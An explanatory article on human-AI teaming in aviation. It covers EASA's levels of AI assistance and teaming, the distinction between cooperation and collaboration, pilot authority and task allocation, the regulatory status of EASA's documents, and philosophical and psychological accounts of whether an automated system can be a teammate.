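# Human-automation teaming in aviation: cooperation, collaboration, shared goals and trust

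## What does it mean to call an automated system part of the crew?

Human-automation teaming is the idea that people and automated systems can work as a team, each doing part of a job and adjusting to what the other is doing. In aviation, the people are mostly pilots and air traffic controllers. NASA researchers call it human-autonomy teaming. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and drafts safety rules for the EU, calls it human-AI teaming and applies the term to systems with at least one AI model. EASA divides it into cooperation, in which the system helps the user reach the user's own goal, and collaboration, in which both work towards a shared goal.

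Airliners have flown most of each flight on autopilot for decades without anybody counting the autopilot as crew. This section explains the newer practice of calling automated systems part of the crew, starting with what a human crew does.

### The people

European air operations rules define a crew member as a person assigned by an operator to duties on board, so a machine cannot legally be one. Calling an automated system "part of the crew" can only describe how work is divided between people and machines.

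A modern airliner normally has two pilots, whose roles differ in both authority and task. The pilot in command, usually the captain, has final authority over the flight and is responsible for its safety. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, either by hand or by setting targets for the autopilot. The pilot monitoring works the radio, reads the checklists, and watches both the aircraft and the other pilot. Even in an all-human crew, the pilot flying is not always the pilot in command, because the captain and first officer commonly swap the flying and monitoring roles from one flight to the next. A first officer may fly an entire flight while the captain monitors and stays in command.

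Monitoring is only useful if the monitoring pilot speaks up, and for a long time many didn't. In December 1978 a United Airlines DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The flight engineer said another fifteen minutes would leave them low on fuel. The captain kept circling, the engines stopped for lack of fuel, and ten people died in the crash. US investigators faulted the captain for not responding to the fuel state and the other two crew members for not getting their concern across. Accidents like this led to crew resource management (CRM), training that United introduced in the early 1980s and regulators later made compulsory for airline crews.

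CRM taught pilots to state their intentions aloud. Before an approach, the pilot flying briefs the plan and the point at which the crew will abandon it, so the other pilot can check events against the briefing. CRM also taught junior pilots to challenge their captains, and captains to expect it. A first officer who sees the speed falling too low calls it out, then says plainly what has to happen and, as a last resort, takes the controls.

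The Portland accident also illustrates situation awareness, a person's perception of what is happening, understanding of what it means and expectation of what comes next. For fuel, perception is reading the gauge, understanding is realising that the quantity is small for an aircraft with its landing gear down, and expectation is working out that the engines will stop before the aircraft reaches the runway. A crew can read the gauge correctly and still run out of fuel. EASA reasons that a system holds data about a situation without being aware of it, so it prefers the term "situation representation" for the machine counterpart, though for ease of reading it still writes of "shared situation awareness" between user and system.

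### The automation they already have

Three systems do most of the automatic flying. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to reach or hold a target such as a heading, an altitude or a rate of descent. The autothrottle adjusts engine thrust, usually to hold a speed. The flight management system is a computer that works out a path and a set of speeds from the route, aircraft weight and winds that the crew enter. It can pass the path and speeds to the other two systems as targets.

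Each of these systems has several modes. A mode is a way of behaving that continues until a pilot or the system's own logic switches to another. The same input can have different effects in different modes. On early Airbus A320s, one knob set the descent in two modes, and the digits 33 meant a slope of 3.3 degrees in one and 3,300 feet a minute in the other. At an approach speed of 140 knots, a 3.3-degree slope is roughly 800 feet a minute, so a pilot who meant to set the slope but was in the other mode would descend about four times as fast as intended. A small panel on the flight display shows which modes are active, and pilots learn to read it aloud when it changes. Some changes happen automatically, for instance when the autopilot levels off at the altitude the crew selected.

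In EASA's example of collaboration, the system controls speed during a descent with the throttles and airbrakes while the pilot handles attitude and trim. Pilots already do something close to this when they fly by hand with the autothrottle engaged. Dividing the tasks can't be what makes a system a team member, since the autothrottle isn't considered one.

### What machine learning changes

With conventional flight software, engineers specify what the system must do in each condition, write code that does it, and trace each piece of code back to a requirement. An autopilot may have a confusing number of modes, but someone defined each one.

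A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from data. In supervised learning, the type that EASA treats most fully, developers assemble examples labelled with the right answers. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal parameters to reduce the difference between the model's output and those answers. A model that finds a runway in a camera image learns from labelled pictures of runways and contains no written rule for what a runway looks like. EASA has therefore proposed "learning assurance", which adds to the usual tracing of requirements evidence that the data are correct and represent the conditions in which the aircraft will fly, and that the model performs well on inputs it was not trained on.

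EASA's guidance on teaming covers only models that developers have frozen by the time of approval, so it excludes systems that keep learning in flight. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) points out that a frozen model can be fully deterministic, with the same input always producing the same output, and still be unpredictable, because its output for a new input depends on how that input relates to the training data. Small variations in the input, even ones that a person couldn't perceive, may alter the result. A pilot who knows the modes of an autopilot can in principle work out what it will do next, but a learned model may have no comparable set of rules to know.

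The boundary between conventional automation and AI-based systems is not sharp. EASA's definition of AI, adopted from the draft EU AI Act, covers technology that generates outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives that humans set. Read literally, it would include much ordinary flight automation, so EASA states that it is not targeting rule-based algorithms it has already certified. An AI-based system also consists largely of conventional parts, since a single subsystem containing a learned model is enough for the whole system to count as AI-based.

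### What EASA means by teaming

The second issue of EASA's concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, defines human-AI teaming in general as cooperation or collaboration between a user and an AI-based system to reach goals. Depending on how mature the system is, teaming "may involve a shared understanding of goals, roles and processes", where processes are ways of making decisions and solving problems. Teaming also "implies the development of trust and an effective interaction".

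The two verbs differ in strength. Shared understanding is optional, so a system can count as half of a team without it, whereas human crews hold briefings to make sure that both pilots have the same plan in mind. Trust, however, is part of teaming by definition. As a description, this is doubtful, because a designer can build a system that meets every other part of the definition and find that pilots don't trust it, or trust it too much. EASA (2026) itself warns, in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, that operators may over-trust or under-trust the information a system gives them. The sentence makes more sense as an aim for designers, and elsewhere in the concept paper EASA asks that a system's design foster trust through clear interaction and explanation.

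The practical content of the term is in a scale of levels, which turns on who decides and who acts:

- At Level 1, assistance, the system supports a decision, but the user makes it and carries out every action.
- At Level 2, teaming, the system can also select and carry out actions by itself. The user directs and oversees it and can override it at any time.
- At Level 3, advanced automation, the system has full authority to make and carry out decisions, with a person monitoring remotely or with no person involved.

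Many of the cockpit systems that developers now show appear to belong at Level 1. AVweb's September 2026 news report *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes FOR-DEC AI, a Kairós Aeroespacial product that helps crews organise information, compare options and spot uncertainty while making a decision. The company stresses that the pilot still decides. By that description, the system is an adviser, and EASA's term "teaming" would not apply to it.

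Even at Level 2, EASA describes only a partial release of authority to the system, under the full oversight of a user who remains accountable throughout, and it considers that accountability stays as it is in current practice. The system may take over part of what the pilot flying does, but it does not share the role of pilot in command. The definition refers to a single "end user", whereas an airliner has two pilots with different jobs. EASA addresses this in a separate objective, under which a company seeking approval should list every intended user, with that person's role and responsibilities, and state for each whether the relation to the system is cooperation, collaboration or neither.

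EASA also states in the same concept paper that it will at first accept supervised learning only outside the most demanding assurance levels, which for aircraft are the two for functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. Europe has largely specified human-AI teaming before the systems exist, and the agency concedes that current technology may not be able to meet some of the paper's objectives.

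### Which documents count, and for how much

Four EASA documents carry this vocabulary, and none of them is a binding rule.

The Roadmap is a plan that EASA issued in May 2023 "for information purposes only". It identifies shared authority between humans and AI-based systems as a problem that needs guidance, and it proposes regulating in two steps, first with general AI requirements for all of aviation and then with adaptations for each field.

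Issue 02 of the concept paper is guidance. EASA published it on 6 March 2024, according to *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia. EASA presented human-AI teaming as the main new concept in that issue. The paper carries a notice that it is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance", but EASA may refer to it in the papers it draws up for an individual certification project. According to the Roadmap, the agency was already applying the earlier concept papers through special conditions, which are requirements that a regulator adds for one product when the existing rules don't cover a novel feature. Through these conditions, guidance can become binding for a single applicant.

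On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, which is how the agency puts draft material out for comment. The notice proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, as aviation's response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Detailed specifications are technical standards that the agency issues itself, and they rank below the regulations that the European Commission adopts. The proposal's scope includes teaming, and Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* quotes the agency's aim of preparing for requirements on both AI-based assistance and "AI-human teaming". Comments closed in March 2026, and on 10 September AVweb reported that EASA had yet to publish its responses.

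Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, dated 3 June 2026, is draft guidance on which EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August. It extends the earlier paper to Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit rules and knowledge). Issue 02 remains the reference for teaming until EASA adopts a final version of Issue 03.

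A second rule proposal is due to adapt the general framework to each field of aviation. Bailey reported in November 2025 that EASA would issue it during 2026, but it had not appeared by 10 September 2026, when AVweb described it as forthcoming. EASA's list of proposals, *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, had no second AI entry at the end of May, and the next proposal in the series, EASA's *NPA 2026-02* (2026), concerns environmental protection. The second AI proposal probably matters more for crews than the first. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the whole rulemaking task, includes the regulations on air operations, pilot licensing and controller licensing among those the agency intends to amend. Any new duty for a pilot working with an AI-based system would most naturally go in those regulations.

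The binding rules today are those of ordinary aviation law: the EU's Basic Regulation on civil aviation, the regulations under it on airworthiness, operations and licensing, and any special conditions EASA has attached to a particular project. The AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, but it applies to aircraft mostly indirectly. EASA explains that Article 108 of the Act amends the Basic Regulation, and that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems must then be written into aviation's own rules. This has not yet happened for teaming, so a pilot flying with a Level 2 system now would be subject to operating rules written for a human crew.

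## What separates cooperation from collaboration?

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper divides Level 2 of its scale, teaming, into cooperation (Level 2A) and collaboration (Level 2B). Cooperation includes a system that extends the flaps once the pilot has decided to start an approach, while collaboration includes a virtual co-pilot that exchanges plans with the pilot in plain language and takes over the radio when the pilot is busy.

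### The two definitions

In cooperation, the system works towards the user's own goal. It follows a division of tasks that the developer set in advance, and it gives the user feedback on how it is carrying out decisions and actions. EASA describes this as a "directive approach". In collaboration, the user and the system share a goal and solve problems through a "co-constructive approach", which seems to mean that both contribute to the solution. They share situation awareness and can change their strategy and division of tasks as they work.

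| | Cooperation (2A) | Collaboration (2B) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The user's own | Shared, and defined in advance |
| Division of tasks | Set in advance | Adjustable in real time |
| Situation awareness | Need not be shared | Shared |
| Communication | Feedback to the user, otherwise not essential | Essential |
| User's authority | Full | Partial |

The shared goal is the hardest of these to check. Suppose a pilot wants to reach 3,000 feet by a certain point, and the system manages the speed on the way down. The throttles move the same way whether we describe the descent as the pilot's goal, with the system helping, or as a goal that both share. EASA also asks the company seeking approval to identify each user's goals and main tasks with the system, so the user and the system don't work out the shared goal between them.

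Cooperation and collaboration might differ when the pilot's intentions change, such as when the pilot abandons an approach. In cooperation, the pilot's goal is the only one, so this decision changes it. In collaboration, the pilot and the automation share a predefined goal, and the definition of collaboration does not specify whether one member can change it alone.

Cooperation and collaboration are easier to tell apart in practice by looking at situation awareness and communication. Even in cooperation (Level 2A), information has to flow from the system to the user, because a pilot can't direct a system without knowing what it is doing. Collaboration also needs information to flow from the user to the system. To take over the radio when the pilot is busy with an engine failure, for example, the system needs some data about what the pilot is doing.

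### Who decides and who acts

EASA built its levels on a model that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000, which divides work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing between options and carrying out the choice. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. A European research project called HARVIS later distinguished automation that supports a person in a function from automation that performs the function itself. EASA adopted both ideas and added a scale for how closely the user controls what the system does automatically.

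| Level | What the system does | User's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Supports the gathering and analysis of information | Full |
| 1B, human assistance | Supports the user's decisions | Full |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts automatically on directed decisions | Full |
| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts automatically, supervised by the user | Partial |
| 3A, safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts automatically, safeguarded by the user | Limited, upon alerting |
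| 3B, non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts automatically with no user involved | Not applicable |

Authority here means the ability to make decisions without needing the other member's approval. The words "directed", "supervised" and "safeguarded" describe how much of it the user keeps:

- When a system is directed, the user can monitor its tasks, cross-check every decision and intervene in every action.
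- When it is supervised, the user can still monitor its tasks and intervene in every action, but the system makes some decisions and carries out some actions in "relative independence". The user and the system maintain shared situation awareness while this happens.
- When it is safeguarded, the user oversees the operation and can override selected decisions and actions when an alert shows that safety or security requires it.

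For example, a learned system might steer an aircraft around thunderstorms. Under direction, it would display each route change, and the pilot could compare the change with the weather radar and cancel it. Under supervision, it might choose and fly small deviations without waiting for the pilot to check each one, but it would keep the pilot informed, and the pilot could stop any turn. Under safeguarding, it would reroute the aircraft as needed, and a person would step in only after an alert.

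The user keeps full authority from Level 1A to 2A, even as the system does more of the work, and first loses some at 2B. EASA says it split Level 2 into cooperation and collaboration on the basis of who has the authority to decide, although the definitions of the two start with whose goal the work serves.

### Which tasks can change hands

The allocation scheme is the set of all tasks that either the user or the system may hold. The allocation pattern is the set of tasks that the system holds at a given moment. EASA gives the example of a system in charge of an aircraft's altitude. Its scheme might include extending and retracting the flaps, setting thrust, and setting a reference altitude and engaging the autopilot. During cruise, the pattern may consist only of monitoring and managing speed, whereas during the initial climb it may also include the flaps, the thrust and the aircraft's attitude.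 The scheme is the same in both phases, and the system has no access to anything outside it.

Each task belongs to either the user or the system, never both at once, though it can pass from one to the other. This rule prevents a pilot and a system from working the same control against each other.

The scheme for dividing tasks is fixed at both levels. EASA doesn't explain why, but its approval process would be hard to run otherwise. EASA asks the company to describe how users will operate the system, in what conditions and with what division of tasks. The company uses this description to collect suitable data for training and testing the model, and assesses the system's safety in the same context. If a system took on a task outside its scheme, nobody would have collected data for that task or examined the possible failures.

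The pattern is predefined at 2A and dynamic at 2B. A predefined pattern can still vary. A 2A system could have one set of tasks in the climb and another in the cruise, as long as the developer had specified both sets and when to switch between them. At 2B, the pattern is chosen during the flight.

This makes a 2B system much harder to test. If a scheme has five tasks and each can go to either member independently, there are 2^5 = 32 possible patterns, including those in which one member has all five. There are also 32 × 31 = 992 possible direct changes from one pattern to another. A 2A developer can choose two or three patterns and try each with pilots, but a 2B developer has to either show that every pattern and change is safe or prevent some of them from occurring. Real tasks are less independent, so the true numbers would be smaller, but they grow quickly as tasks are added.

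EASA uses the two terms slightly inconsistently. It asks every applicant to document the allocation pattern, but in its advice on how to comply, it asks for a description of the allocation scheme. This makes little difference for a 2A system, because the company can record both. A 2B system has no single pattern to record, so the useful document would describe the scheme and the rules for reallocating tasks within it.

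Those rules matter because the definition of collaboration doesn't specify who may start a reallocation. A pilot might tell the system to take over the radio, or the system might take it over because the pilot has missed two calls. Both count as readjusting tasks in real time, but in the second case the pilot loses a task without having given it up.

### Why a level never changes in flight

A company classifies its system once, at the highest level that any of its functions reaches. A 2B virtual co-pilot is still a 2B system during cruise, even if all it does then is summarise weather reports. EASA contrasts this with scales of automation, on which a system's level can change with the phase of flight or when equipment fails.

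The reason is that the AI level, together with the criticality of the system, determines which of the concept paper's objectives apply to the project. These objectives govern how the company develops the system, so the company needs to know the level long before a pilot uses the system. An obligation to test shared situation awareness would be of little use if it lapsed whenever the system was doing something simple.

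EASA also tells companies to classify a system by the high-level tasks that users perform with it, not by its small internal functions. A landing system might contain a model that identifies the runway in every camera image, many times a second, without a pilot checking each result. The pilot's task is the landing, so if the pilot monitors the landing and can take over, the system is Level 2 at most, even though runway identification alone could look like non-supervised decision-making (Level 3B). If in doubt, the company should assume the higher level.

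### Four examples

EASA illustrates the boundaries between levels with short examples. They are easiest to follow if you ask what the system adds to the user's information, then who decides, who acts, and how far the user can still intervene.

**Radio-frequency suggestion (1B).** A flight crew changes radio frequency many times on a journey. The system proposes the next frequency, and the pilot validates or amends it. This goes beyond 1A because the system offers a choice rather than only presenting information more clearly. EASA accepts that two alternatives are enough to count as a choice. The pilot makes the decision, so the system stays within Level 1, at 1B.

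The classification is less clear if the system then tunes the radio. In its overview of the levels, EASA states that the user carries out all actions at Level 1. In a later note, it says that a Level 1 system may carry out actions automatically and that this doesn't affect the classification. But it also classifies a system as 2A if it automatically carries out a course of action after the user has decided on it. A system that tunes the radio once the pilot has accepted the frequency therefore fits both 2A and Level 1 as described in the note. Perhaps EASA means to distinguish one simple action from a sequence that the system manages over time, but it doesn't say so.

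The boundary between 1A and 1B can be blurry too. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) presents HaGen, a tool that uses past incident reports to draft possible hazard scenarios for safety analysts. The paper classifies HaGen as 1A because an expert reviews every scenario before it enters any certification document and the model makes no decisions. Both reasons would apply equally to 1B, where the user also makes every decision. A better argument for 1A is that HaGen helps the analyst see more of what could go wrong but doesn't propose what to do about it. Still, an analyst who accepts or rejects each scenario is rather like a pilot who accepts or amends a frequency, and EASA's advice for doubtful cases would point to 1B.

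**Automatic approach configuration (2A).** Before landing, an airliner needs its flaps and landing gear extended in sequence and at suitable speeds. The pilot decides to configure the aircraft and the system carries out the steps, which fits cooperation for three reasons. The system performs a course of action itself, which puts it above Level 1. The pilot can watch each step and stop it, and so keeps full authority. The division of work is settled beforehand, and the system doesn't propose swapping the configuration for another task.

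A **virtual co-pilot in a reduced crew (2B)** does part of the missing pilot's work when an aircraft flies with fewer pilots than usual. The pilot and the system share a set of goals and divide the tasks between them. In EASA's description, they communicate in natural language so that they can efficiently adjust strategies and decisions as they go. The system also takes over some decision-making authority. If its developer removed the ability to redivide tasks and required the pilot to cross-check every decision, it would be a 2A system, even if it were still called a virtual co-pilot.

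One operator supervising a drone fleet is an example of Level 3A. The drones fly largely by themselves, and the operator ends a drone's flight when an alert calls for it. The operator doesn't follow every decision each drone makes, and can override the system only where safety requires it. That limit rules out Level 2, where the user must be able to intervene throughout. The case isn't 3B either, because someone still oversees the fleet.

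The drone example shows that a level depends on more than the software. If the same flight software ran on a single drone, with an operator who watched it continuously and could intervene in anything it did, the arrangement would meet the test for Level 2. The fleet is at Level 3 because one person has to divide their attention among many aircraft, which is a choice about operations. A company that assigned more drones to each operator might therefore need to reclassify its system even if the software stayed the same.

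### Why an autopilot has no level

An ordinary autopilot behaves much like a 2A system. It serves the pilot's goal, such as holding an altitude the pilot selected. It has a predefined set of tasks, displays its active modes, and lets the pilot disconnect it. But it contains no machine-learning model, and EASA applies the scheme only to systems that contain one.

The scheme therefore classifies relations between users and systems, but only for one kind of technology. If a manufacturer replaced one component of an autopilot with a learned model and kept the controls, displays and behaviour the same, the pilot might notice no difference, but the manufacturer would now have to classify the system and meet the objectives for teaming. It is reasonable to require evidence about data and training only for learned components, since conventional ones don't need it. Also limiting the objectives about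 how people and systems work together to learned components is harder to defend, because pilots had trouble following automatic mode changes long before any of the software used machine learning.

Proposed Issue 03 may make the boundary harder to explain, because it brings symbolic AI into scope. Once the guidance covers systems built from explicit rules, lacking a learned model is no longer enough to explain why an autopilot is excluded. The exclusion would then depend more on EASA's separate assurance that it isn't targeting rule-based algorithms it has already certified.

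### Do the definitions hold?

The largest difficulty concerns authority. At Level 2B the user has only partial authority, but EASA also makes it a "strong prerequisite" for all of Level 2 that the user can intervene in every "decision-making and/or action implementation" of the system. EASA defines having authority as being able to decide without the other member's approval. By that definition, a pilot who can stop any of the system's actions without the system's approval seems to have full authority.

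One solution is to treat authority as something both members can have at once. Each could then decide without the other's approval, and "partial" would mean that the pilot is no longer the only one with authority. This makes sense of 2B but causes a problem at 2A. In one of EASA's examples of 2A, when the aircraft reaches the height where a crew must either continue or give up the approach, the system decides to proceed with an automatic landing. The pilot can overrule it and go around, but the system didn't need approval to decide, so on this reading the pilot's authority would be partial at 2A as well.

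The words "and/or" allow a better reading. EASA's description of a supervised system mentions intervening in every action but leaves out cross-checking every decision. On this reading, the user can stop any action at both levels, but can check and veto every decision only at 2A. I think this is closest to what EASA intends, though it leaves a gap because some decisions don't lead to an action. If a virtual co-pilot's software classes a fuel discrepancy as too small to report, the pilot has no action to stop and may never learn that the software made a decision.

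Time limits the pilot's veto at both levels. An airliner flying at 140 knots down a 3-degree slope is about 16 seconds from the runway when it passes 200 feet, a common decision height. A pilot who can see the runway can judge in that time whether continuing is sensible, but probably couldn't if they first had to work out why the system chose to continue. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA acknowledges that placing a human "in the loop" isn't enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, which is a more useful question than whether an override exists.

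A second inconsistency concerns what collaboration requires. The main definition in Issue 02 has the user and the system working "together and jointly" towards a shared goal. The later chapter on human factors still allows collaborators to "work individually on a defined goal", a phrase that EASA dropped from the main definition. The phrase is harmless if it means only that members do separate tasks for the same purpose, as human pilots do. But if it means that each member may have a separate goal, then the shared goal, which the main definition puts first, becomes optional.

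Finally, EASA's definition of collaboration combines properties that don't always occur together. A system might let the pilot hand over tasks at any moment by voice, while leaving every decision open to the pilot's cross-check. Its task allocation would be dynamic, as at 2B, but the user would have full authority, as at 2A. Another system might have a fixed set of tasks but make decisions within it fairly independently, so its task allocation would fit 2A and the user's authority would fit 2B. The instruction to assume the higher level in case of doubt would place both systems at 2B, so that level may come to include systems that have little in common. Even EASA's example of a 2B goal, a descent in which the system manages speed and the pilot manages attitude, doesn't describe any task being transferred between them.

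Real-time reallocation of tasks is the most practical of the proposed differences to test. An assessor can put a crew and a system in a simulator, give them an unexpected problem and see whether tasks move between them. Authority probably matters more for safety, but EASA's wording is least clear there. A shared goal adds little to either criterion for distinguishing cooperation from collaboration.

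### How the wording has changed

When EASA announced its first concept paper in December 2021, it expected Level 2 systems to involve more "collaboration and even teaming", so teaming was apparently the stronger word then. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (2024) reproduces an earlier version of the table of levels, which has a single Level 2 named "Human-AI Collaboration". That level covers any automatic decisions and actions that a person oversees and can override, so the automatic approach configuration would have counted as collaboration.

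The 2023 draft of Issue 02 called Level 2 "human-machine collaboration" in the foreword and "human-machine teaming" in the introduction, while the EASA notice that opened the draft for comment used "human-AI teaming". The final text of March 2024 uses "human-AI teaming" in both the foreword and the introduction. "AI" fits the scope of the paper better than "machine", since an ordinary autopilot is also a machine. EASA also renamed Level 3, from "more autonomous machine" to "advanced automation".

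EASA also made changes of substance. The draft covered only supervised learning, and the final version added unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data. In the human factors material, the part on teaming grew from about three pages to about eight, and the part on how users and systems interact grew from about four to about ten.

The older vocabulary is still in use. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article about what the framework means for aviation training, quotes a description that uses "human-AI collaboration" for Level 2 as a whole and "collaboration" for 2B. When a product is said to be designed for human-AI collaboration, readers have to find out whether its maker means all of Level 2 or only 2B.

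In NPA 2025-07, its rule proposal of November 2025, EASA still used "human-AI teaming" for all of Level 2, not only 2B, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Cooperation therefore counted as teaming too. The draft specifications draw on the concept paper for assurance, human factors and ethics.

EASA changed the label for Level 2 again in 2026. When it announced Proposed Issue 03 in June, it described Level 2 in the previous issue as "human-AI cooperation and collaboration", although that issue had called it "human-AI teaming". The September conference paper uses "human-AI cooperation or collaboration" and mentions teaming only as a concept from Issue 02. EASA may simply have wanted a name for the level that matches the names of its two halves. The change could also be a first step towards keeping "teaming" for 2B, where it fits better, but EASA doesn't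 restrict the term that way in either text.

The conference paper also has a Level 0 below the levels in Issue 02. EASA describes it as automated gathering and analysis of information with no direct interaction with a user and no link to decision-making. This gives Level 1A a lower boundary, since a system must now have a user to qualify.

At the other end of the scale, Issue 02 separated 3A from 3B only by whether a user was in the loop, and EASA promised to refine the boundary when it wrote guidance for Level 3. That guidance appears in proposed Issue 03. The EASA announcement describes the Level 3 user as either remotely present or not present during the operation. A pilot who sits in the cockpit with only limited oversight of the system fits neither description, although Issue 02 mentions a pilot in the cockpit when explaining where 2B ends and 3A begins. If EASA reserved Level 3 for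 remote and absent users, an aircraft with one resting pilot on board would have to qualify as collaboration, and the pilot would have to be able to intervene in everything the system does.

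## Is such a system a teammate or a tool?

EASA predicts in Issue 02 of its concept paper that AI-based systems "will soon become teammates". The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), takes almost the opposite view. Its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says that AI "cannot be a copilot", and that safety depends on pilots understanding that a system containing AI is "just a system".

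Some of this disagreement is only about words. Philosophical and psychological accounts of what it takes to work together help to show which part is about the machines themselves.

Two systems are useful for testing these accounts. The first is the automatic approach configuration in EASA's 2A example, which extends the flaps and landing gear once the pilot has decided to configure the aircraft. The second is a 2B assistant that helps a crew choose a new destination when weather or a closure rules out the planned one. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024), an article from the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, describes this assistant as part of an EU research project called HAIKU. The assistant weighs runway length, remaining fuel, distance and passengers' connections. The crew negotiates with it over the destination but stays in charge.

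### What working together requires

The philosopher Michael Bratman set a demanding standard in *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992). Two people singing a duet cooperate in his sense if they meet three conditions:

- Each responds to what the other intends and does.
- Each is committed to the joint activity, so each intends that the two of them sing the duet, and not only that they themselves sing their part.
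- Each is committed to supporting the other, so if one singer gets lost, the other will help, at least when helping isn't too costly.

Their plans also have to be compatible. If one person intends to paint the house red and the other intends to paint it blue, they aren't yet painting it together.

Bratman excluded "prepackaged cooperation", in which people agree on their parts beforehand and carry them out without responding to each other. The automatic approach configuration comes close to this. Its developer fixed the steps in advance, and it responds to the pilot mainly by starting and stopping. It keeps extending the flaps even if the pilot is struggling with something else.

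The diversion assistant does better on responsiveness, because it can drop an airport that the crew rejects and look for another. A 2B system should also offer some support, since EASA wants it to detect poor decisions in time-critical situations and help the user. It is harder to say whether the assistant has commitment. A first officer intends that the crew land safely, whereas the assistant has a goal that its developer gave it, and whether it intends anything depends on how demanding our definition of intention is. Bratman's wider theory defines intentions largely by their role in planning, so one could say that a system has an intention if it keeps a goal and adjusts its plans to serve it. But a conventional flight management system also does some of this when it recalculates a path for new winds.

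Research on learning draws a distinction that looks more like EASA's. In *The Construction of Shared Knowledge in Collaborative Problem Solving* (1995), Jeremy Roschelle and Stephanie Teasley analysed how students worked together on a computer simulation of velocity and acceleration. They used "cooperation" for dividing the work so that each person is responsible for part of the problem, and "collaboration" for a continuing effort to build and maintain a shared conception of the problem. Pierre Dillenbourg made a similar distinction in *What Do You Mean by Collaborative Learning?* (1999). In his account, cooperating partners split the work, solve their parts separately and assemble the results, while collaborating partners do the work together. He accepted that collaborators also divide the work, but more loosely. One may carry out the task while the other monitors, and they may then swap,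 much as two pilots do.

The 2A system fits cooperation in this sense, and the diversion assistant could fit collaboration. If the crew tells the assistant that a passenger is seriously ill, and it starts ranking airports by how quickly the passenger would reach a hospital, both sides have changed how the problem is framed. But the learning researchers would class some of what EASA calls collaboration as cooperation. In EASA's example of a descent, the system manages speed and the pilot manages attitude, which is a division of labour. EASA also counts it as collaboration when a human and a system work individually on allocated tasks and share their solutions when ready, which is almost how Dillenbourg defined cooperation.

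Dillenbourg expected collaborators to negotiate, with each arguing for a view instead of imposing it by authority. EASA asks a 2B system to propose alternatives and support its positions, but the user can reject a proposal, and the system must then act on the rejection. Collaborators can have unequal status, since a captain can also overrule a first officer. But a first officer who thinks the captain is about to crash can take the controls, while the user of a Level 2 system can override it at any time.

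Jean-Michel Hoc, a psychologist who studied people working with machines in settings such as air traffic control, required much less. In *Towards a Cognitive Approach to Human–Machine Cooperation in Dynamic Situations* (2001), he proposed that two agents cooperate if each pursues goals that can interfere with the other's, and each tries to manage that interference to make the other's work, or a common task, easier. They don't need a common goal. Hoc meant the definition to cover machines, and he accepted that a machine might meet it only in part.

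Even automated approach configuration can meet Hoc's conditions. Flaps have a maximum speed, so a pilot who keeps the aircraft fast at a controller's request prevents the system from extending them. The system is managing this interference if it waits and displays what it is waiting for, but if it stops without explanation, the pilot has to manage it alone. Hoc's account is useful to designers because they can apply it without deciding whether the machine has intentions. For the same reason, it can't distinguish AI-based systems from older automation, some of which also handles conflicts with the pilot's inputs.

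EASA's phrase "co-constructive approach" sounds like the language of research on learning, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that EASA borrowed the idea. The reference list in Issue 02 includes neither that research nor work by Bratman or Hoc. One of the closest entries is a 2019 paper by Roth and colleagues on dividing functions between people and autonomous systems.

### The case for "teammate"

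In *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (2022), Thomas O'Neill and colleagues reviewed the experiments and proposed a definition that avoids most of the philosophical questions. They count a machine as a team member if it has a distinct role, depends on people who also depend on it, works with them towards a common goal, and has at least partial autonomy. They measured autonomy on a ten-step scale from Parasuraman and colleagues' 2000 paper, which EASA also used. Partial autonomy starts at the step where a machine carries out its own suggestion once a person approves it.

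This threshold is lower than EASA's. A radio system that proposes a frequency and tunes it when the pilot accepts would have enough autonomy for O'Neill and colleagues, but EASA gives radio-frequency suggestion as an example of Level 1, which is below teaming. Whether the system is a teammate would then depend on how much it and the pilot rely on each other, which here is very little.

*Human-AI Teaming* (2021), a US National Academies report for the US Air Force, makes the more practical argument that calling people and AI systems a team directs attention to the right problems. Mica Endsley, whose definition of situation awareness EASA uses, chaired the committee that wrote it. The report treats people and AI systems as a team when they have to coordinate to complete a task, and stresses that this doesn't make them equals or take authority away from people. An engineer who thinks of the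 system as a tool may check only whether its output is accurate. Thinking of it as part of a team also raises the questions of whether the person knows what the system is doing, and whether either can recover when the other fails.

*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) goes further and says that 2B differs in kind from 2A. AI up to 2A might still be "just more automation", but a 2B assistant could have intent, form goals and carry out its decisions together with a person. The paper also describes today's AI systems as number-crunching and adds, "Nowhere is there understanding, or a mind, or thought." Both claims can be true only if having intent doesn't require a mind, which is the thin reading of Bratman's condition. The paper notes that no AI-based system in civil aviation yet shares tasks and negotiates in this way, so the strongest case for "teammate" concerns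 equipment that no airline crew was using when the paper appeared in January 2025.

### The case against it

In *Can Robots Be Teammates?* (2007), Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass compared robots with good human teammates, who, according to research on teams, share goals and mental models, put the group's needs before their own, and trust one another. They argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may find them untrustworthy and reject them as teammates. They recommended looking for other ways to organise people and robots, based on what each does well.

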